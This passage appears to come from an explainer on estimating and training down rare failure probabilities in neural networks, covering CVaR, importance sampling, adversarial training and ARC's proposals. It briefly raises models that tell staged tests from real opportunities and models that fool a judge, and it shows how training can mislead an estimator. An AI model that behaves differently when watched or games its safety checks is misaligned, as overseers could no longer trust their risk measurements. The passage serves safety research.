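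Another problem arises when the loss is a judge's yes-or-no verdict on a deterministic output. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes the verdict, so the gradient is zero even on inputs that fail. Developers can instead use a smoother loss or reinforcement learning, which makes the better-scoring replies in a sample more likely. With reinforcement learning, however, if the judge passes every reply in a batch, all the scores are equal and the batch contains no information about how to avoid the failure.

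### Average loss, worst-case loss and estimated probability

A developer can minimize the average loss over the worst fraction α of inputs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average over all inputs. With α = 1% and batches of 1,000, this means training on only the ten inputs with the highest losses in each batch. If failures have the highest losses and their share of all inputs, p, is below α, they make up a share p/α of the worst fraction, which is 100 times p when α = 1%.

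The table compares this with importance sampling from a proposal under which one draw in ten fails.

| Failure probability | Expected failures in 10 million ordinary inputs | Failures' share of the worst 1% | Failures' share of draws from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 0.0001% | 10% |

At a failure probability of 10⁻³, ordinary training encounters about one failure per batch, and CVaR gives it a tenth of the weight instead of a thousandth. At 10⁻⁵, the whole training run contains about 100 failures, and the extra weight from CVaR could make these few examples matter. At 10⁻⁸, both methods will probably miss the failure, because CVaR only changes the weight of inputs already drawn. If α were reduced to 10⁻⁸, failures would make up the entire worst fraction, but a batch would need about 100 million inputs to contain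 one.

With the proposal, a batch of 1,000 contains about 100 failures however small p is. The difficulty is finding such a proposal.

A developer who trains a model to lower an estimate of its failure probability p should minimize the logarithm of the estimate, because the gradient of p usually shrinks along with p. Reducing p from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ changes p by less than 10⁻⁸ but lowers ln p by 2.3, as much as a reduction from 10% to 1% does.

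### Importance sampling and adversarial training

If only the input is random, the importance weights don't depend on the model, so training can lower an importance sampling estimate only by making the model succeed on inputs where it failed. Wu and Hilton point out that this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Conversely, any method of searching for failures can be used as an estimator if the tester can compute the importance weights.

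The importance weights make each failure count in proportion to its probability under the original distribution, whereas simple adversarial training gives equal weight to all the failures it finds.

Both methods depend on the search. If it finds no failures, the estimate is zero and so is the gradient. In the earlier example, the model fails on inputs above 5 or below −4, and the tester's proposal is centered on 5. Training on samples from this proposal could remove all the failures above 5 and reduce the estimate to zero. The true failure probability would fall by less than 1%, because nearly all the failures lie below −4. Wu and Hilton cite evidence that adversarial training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others.

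*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), an undergraduate thesis by Hilton's coauthor Wu, describes a further problem with models that might misbehave deliberately. If a developer stages tempting opportunities for misbehavior and trains the model not to take them, the model might learn only to distinguish staged opportunities from real ones.

### Learning from inputs that don't fail

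An activation-based estimate can provide a gradient even when no sampled input causes a failure. In the earlier Gaussian Logit Difference example, the logit differences had a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 4, which gave an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If training moves the mean to −24, the estimate falls to 10⁻⁹. Every input affects the mean and standard deviation, so every batch contributes to the gradient.

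Wu and Hilton give this kind of training as a reason to keep developing activation methods, even though input searches scored better on their benchmark. The estimates from activation methods do not correspond to any known way of searching for failures, so training a model to minimize them would be a new way to make failures rarer. Wu and Hilton did not test this.

Gradient descent also requires an estimate that changes smoothly with the weights. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) counts how many recombined activations produce the target, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the count. A developer would have to replace the count with a smooth approximation.

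Latent adversarial training is a related method in which the developer looks for a small change to the model's activations, rather than an input, that causes a failure, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Wu and Hilton note that this can work even when failing inputs are hard to find. They cite two 2024 papers, by Casper and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues, which report that the method makes language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviors.

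Some of the changes may not correspond to any real input, in which case part of the training effort is wasted. The method also doesn't estimate p, so the developer needs another way to find out how much the risk has fallen.

### Optimizing the inputs against the model

ARC proposes optimizing the input distribution D as well as the model. One process adjusts D to raise the probability that the judge flags the model's output, while another adjusts the model to lower that probability.

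Adversarial training needs actual examples of failing inputs, whereas this scheme needs only an estimate of p under D. In principle, D could therefore include inputs that nobody can produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. The developer could then train the model not to misbehave when given those factors, without knowing what they are.

ARC regards the scheme as a starting point because it needs efficient estimates of rare failures and a judge that the model can't fool. ARC hopes that mechanistic estimates will be efficient enough and that mechanistic anomaly detection will solve the problem of a fooled judge. Training would then minimize the probability that either the judge or the anomaly detector flags the output, so fooling the judge alone would not lower the loss.

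### Experiments with small networks

Wu's thesis tests whether gradient descent can use an estimate deduced from the weights. Each network had fewer than 100 weights and had to find the position of the second-largest number in a random list. The aim was to maximize accuracy, which has a zero gradient on any single example because a small change in the weights almost never changes the answer. Developers usually minimize a smooth substitute, cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answer a higher probability.

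Wu calculated the exact accuracy for lists of three numbers. Planes divide the possible inputs into a limited number of regions, and within each region the network's logits are linear functions of the input. These planes cut the surface of a sphere into polygons. The accuracy is the share of that surface covered by polygons in which the network's answer is correct.

Wu further trained a network that had finished training on cross-entropy, this time on the exact accuracy, which rose from 83.8% to 85.4%. Training on a smoothed version of accuracy, computed from random samples, gained 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.6. But training on the exact accuracy was unstable, and when Wu continued it, accuracy soon dropped to 83.1% and took a while to recover.

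For longer lists, there are too many regions for an exact calculation. Wu's program kept at most 10,000 of them and approximated the inputs in each with a normal distribution. Across 16 networks, training on this deduced estimate usually gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy, but training on the smoothed accuracy usually did best. In one case where the deduced estimate did best, it was many percentage points too low, but the true accuracy closely followed its changes. An inaccurate estimate can therefore be a good training target if its error stays roughly constant as the weights change.

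Smoothed accuracy would be less useful for rare failures. It produces a strong gradient only on inputs where the network is close to changing its answer, and a batch of ordinary inputs may contain none that are close to a rare failure.

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation, which calculates statistics of a network's activations from its weights, in an experiment they call mechanistic distillation. They trained a student network with 8 activations per hidden layer to imitate a random teacher network with 16. Both had four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. Wu and colleagues estimated it by treating the two networks as one larger network with a shared input.

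One experiment compared 256 steps of this training with 256 steps of ordinary training on 36 random inputs at a time, which took about as much arithmetic. The student learned to imitate the teacher in both cases, but mechanistic distillation was slightly less efficient, possibly because random errors in a sampled loss tend to cancel over many steps. The calculated loss has no random error, but its bias can push the weights in the same direction at every step.

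Wu and colleagues also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used a similar method to train small models on tasks such as recognizing MNIST digits. These experiments show that gradient descent can use deduced estimates. But the experiments concern ordinary losses and errors that occur in several percent of cases or more, so they are not evidence that training can reduce a failure probability of 10⁻⁸.

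### When the estimate falls but the risk does not

The main objection to training on an estimate is that a change in the weights can lower the estimate either by reducing the risk or by making the estimator underestimate it. Gradient descent follows the gradient of the estimate, so it can produce either kind of change.

An example with QLD's independence assumption shows how this could happen. Suppose a simplified version of QLD always splits the activations into the same two parts, a and b. Each part is usually 0 and is otherwise equally likely to be 4 or −4. The model fails when both are 4. The estimator measures how often each part is 4 and multiplies the two frequencies.

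| | When a and b are nonzero | Estimate | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Each on 1 input in 500, independently | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| After training, intended result | Each on 1 input in 25,000, independently | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| After training, misleading result | Both on the same 1 input in 25,000, with independent signs | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |

In the misleading result, the estimate falls by a factor of 2,500 while the true failure probability rises tenfold. The correlation between a and b is zero throughout, so checking for correlation would not reveal the problem. Training to lower the estimate does not favor the intended result, and it will tend to produce the misleading one if activating both parts on the same inputs also helps the model with its ordinary task.

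Choosing among finished models can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that all have p = 10⁻⁶, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be around 3 × 10⁻⁹, although that model is no safer than the others.

### Possible remedies

A developer can check the result with a held-out estimator, one not used in training. In the example, 300,000 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and even one would be strong evidence against the estimate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A held-out estimator would not help if it also assumed that the parts of an activation are independent. GA-AMLS, the splitting method for activations, makes this assumption, so it could make the same mistake.

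Wu checked the accuracy of the trained networks by sampling, and Wu and colleagues compared their calculated loss with a sampled one during training. Both checks were easy because the quantities were common enough to sample. For a failure probability near 10⁻⁹, the developer would need a second, held-out estimator that is accurate at that scale. If the developer keeps retraining until a model passes the check, the held-out estimator's errors also affect which model is selected.

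Another possible remedy is to update the estimator during training. The estimator has to learn that a and b now occur together. Measuring the activations again after every step is not enough, because QLD gives the same estimate for both results in the table no matter how recent its data are.

ARC's "train and explain" proposal is meant to provide this information. In it, a second algorithm follows the training and records the structure that training creates. If this algorithm recorded the connection between a and b, the estimate would rise to 10⁻⁵, and training would push toward undoing the change. ARC wants the explanation to be short partly so that computing gradients through it is as fast as computing them through the network.

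However, ARC's conjecture doesn't directly cover this use. The conjecture is that any given training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm, but here the training algorithm would depend on the explanations. ARC's early work on trained weights also concerned a network that learns to match a target function, not one that learns to lower an estimate of its own failures.

ARC's scheme for optimizing the inputs could also expose the misleading result. If D makes the inputs that activate both parts 1,000 times as common, they become 4% of all inputs. The estimate rises to 0.04% and the true failure probability to 1%. If D contains only those inputs, both values are 25%. Optimizing D to raise the estimate therefore shifts it toward the inputs on which the model fails, and the estimator's error disappears once D contains only inputs that activate both parts. ARC has described this scheme but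 not tested it, and it would work only if the optimization could find those inputs, which are originally 1 in every 25,000.
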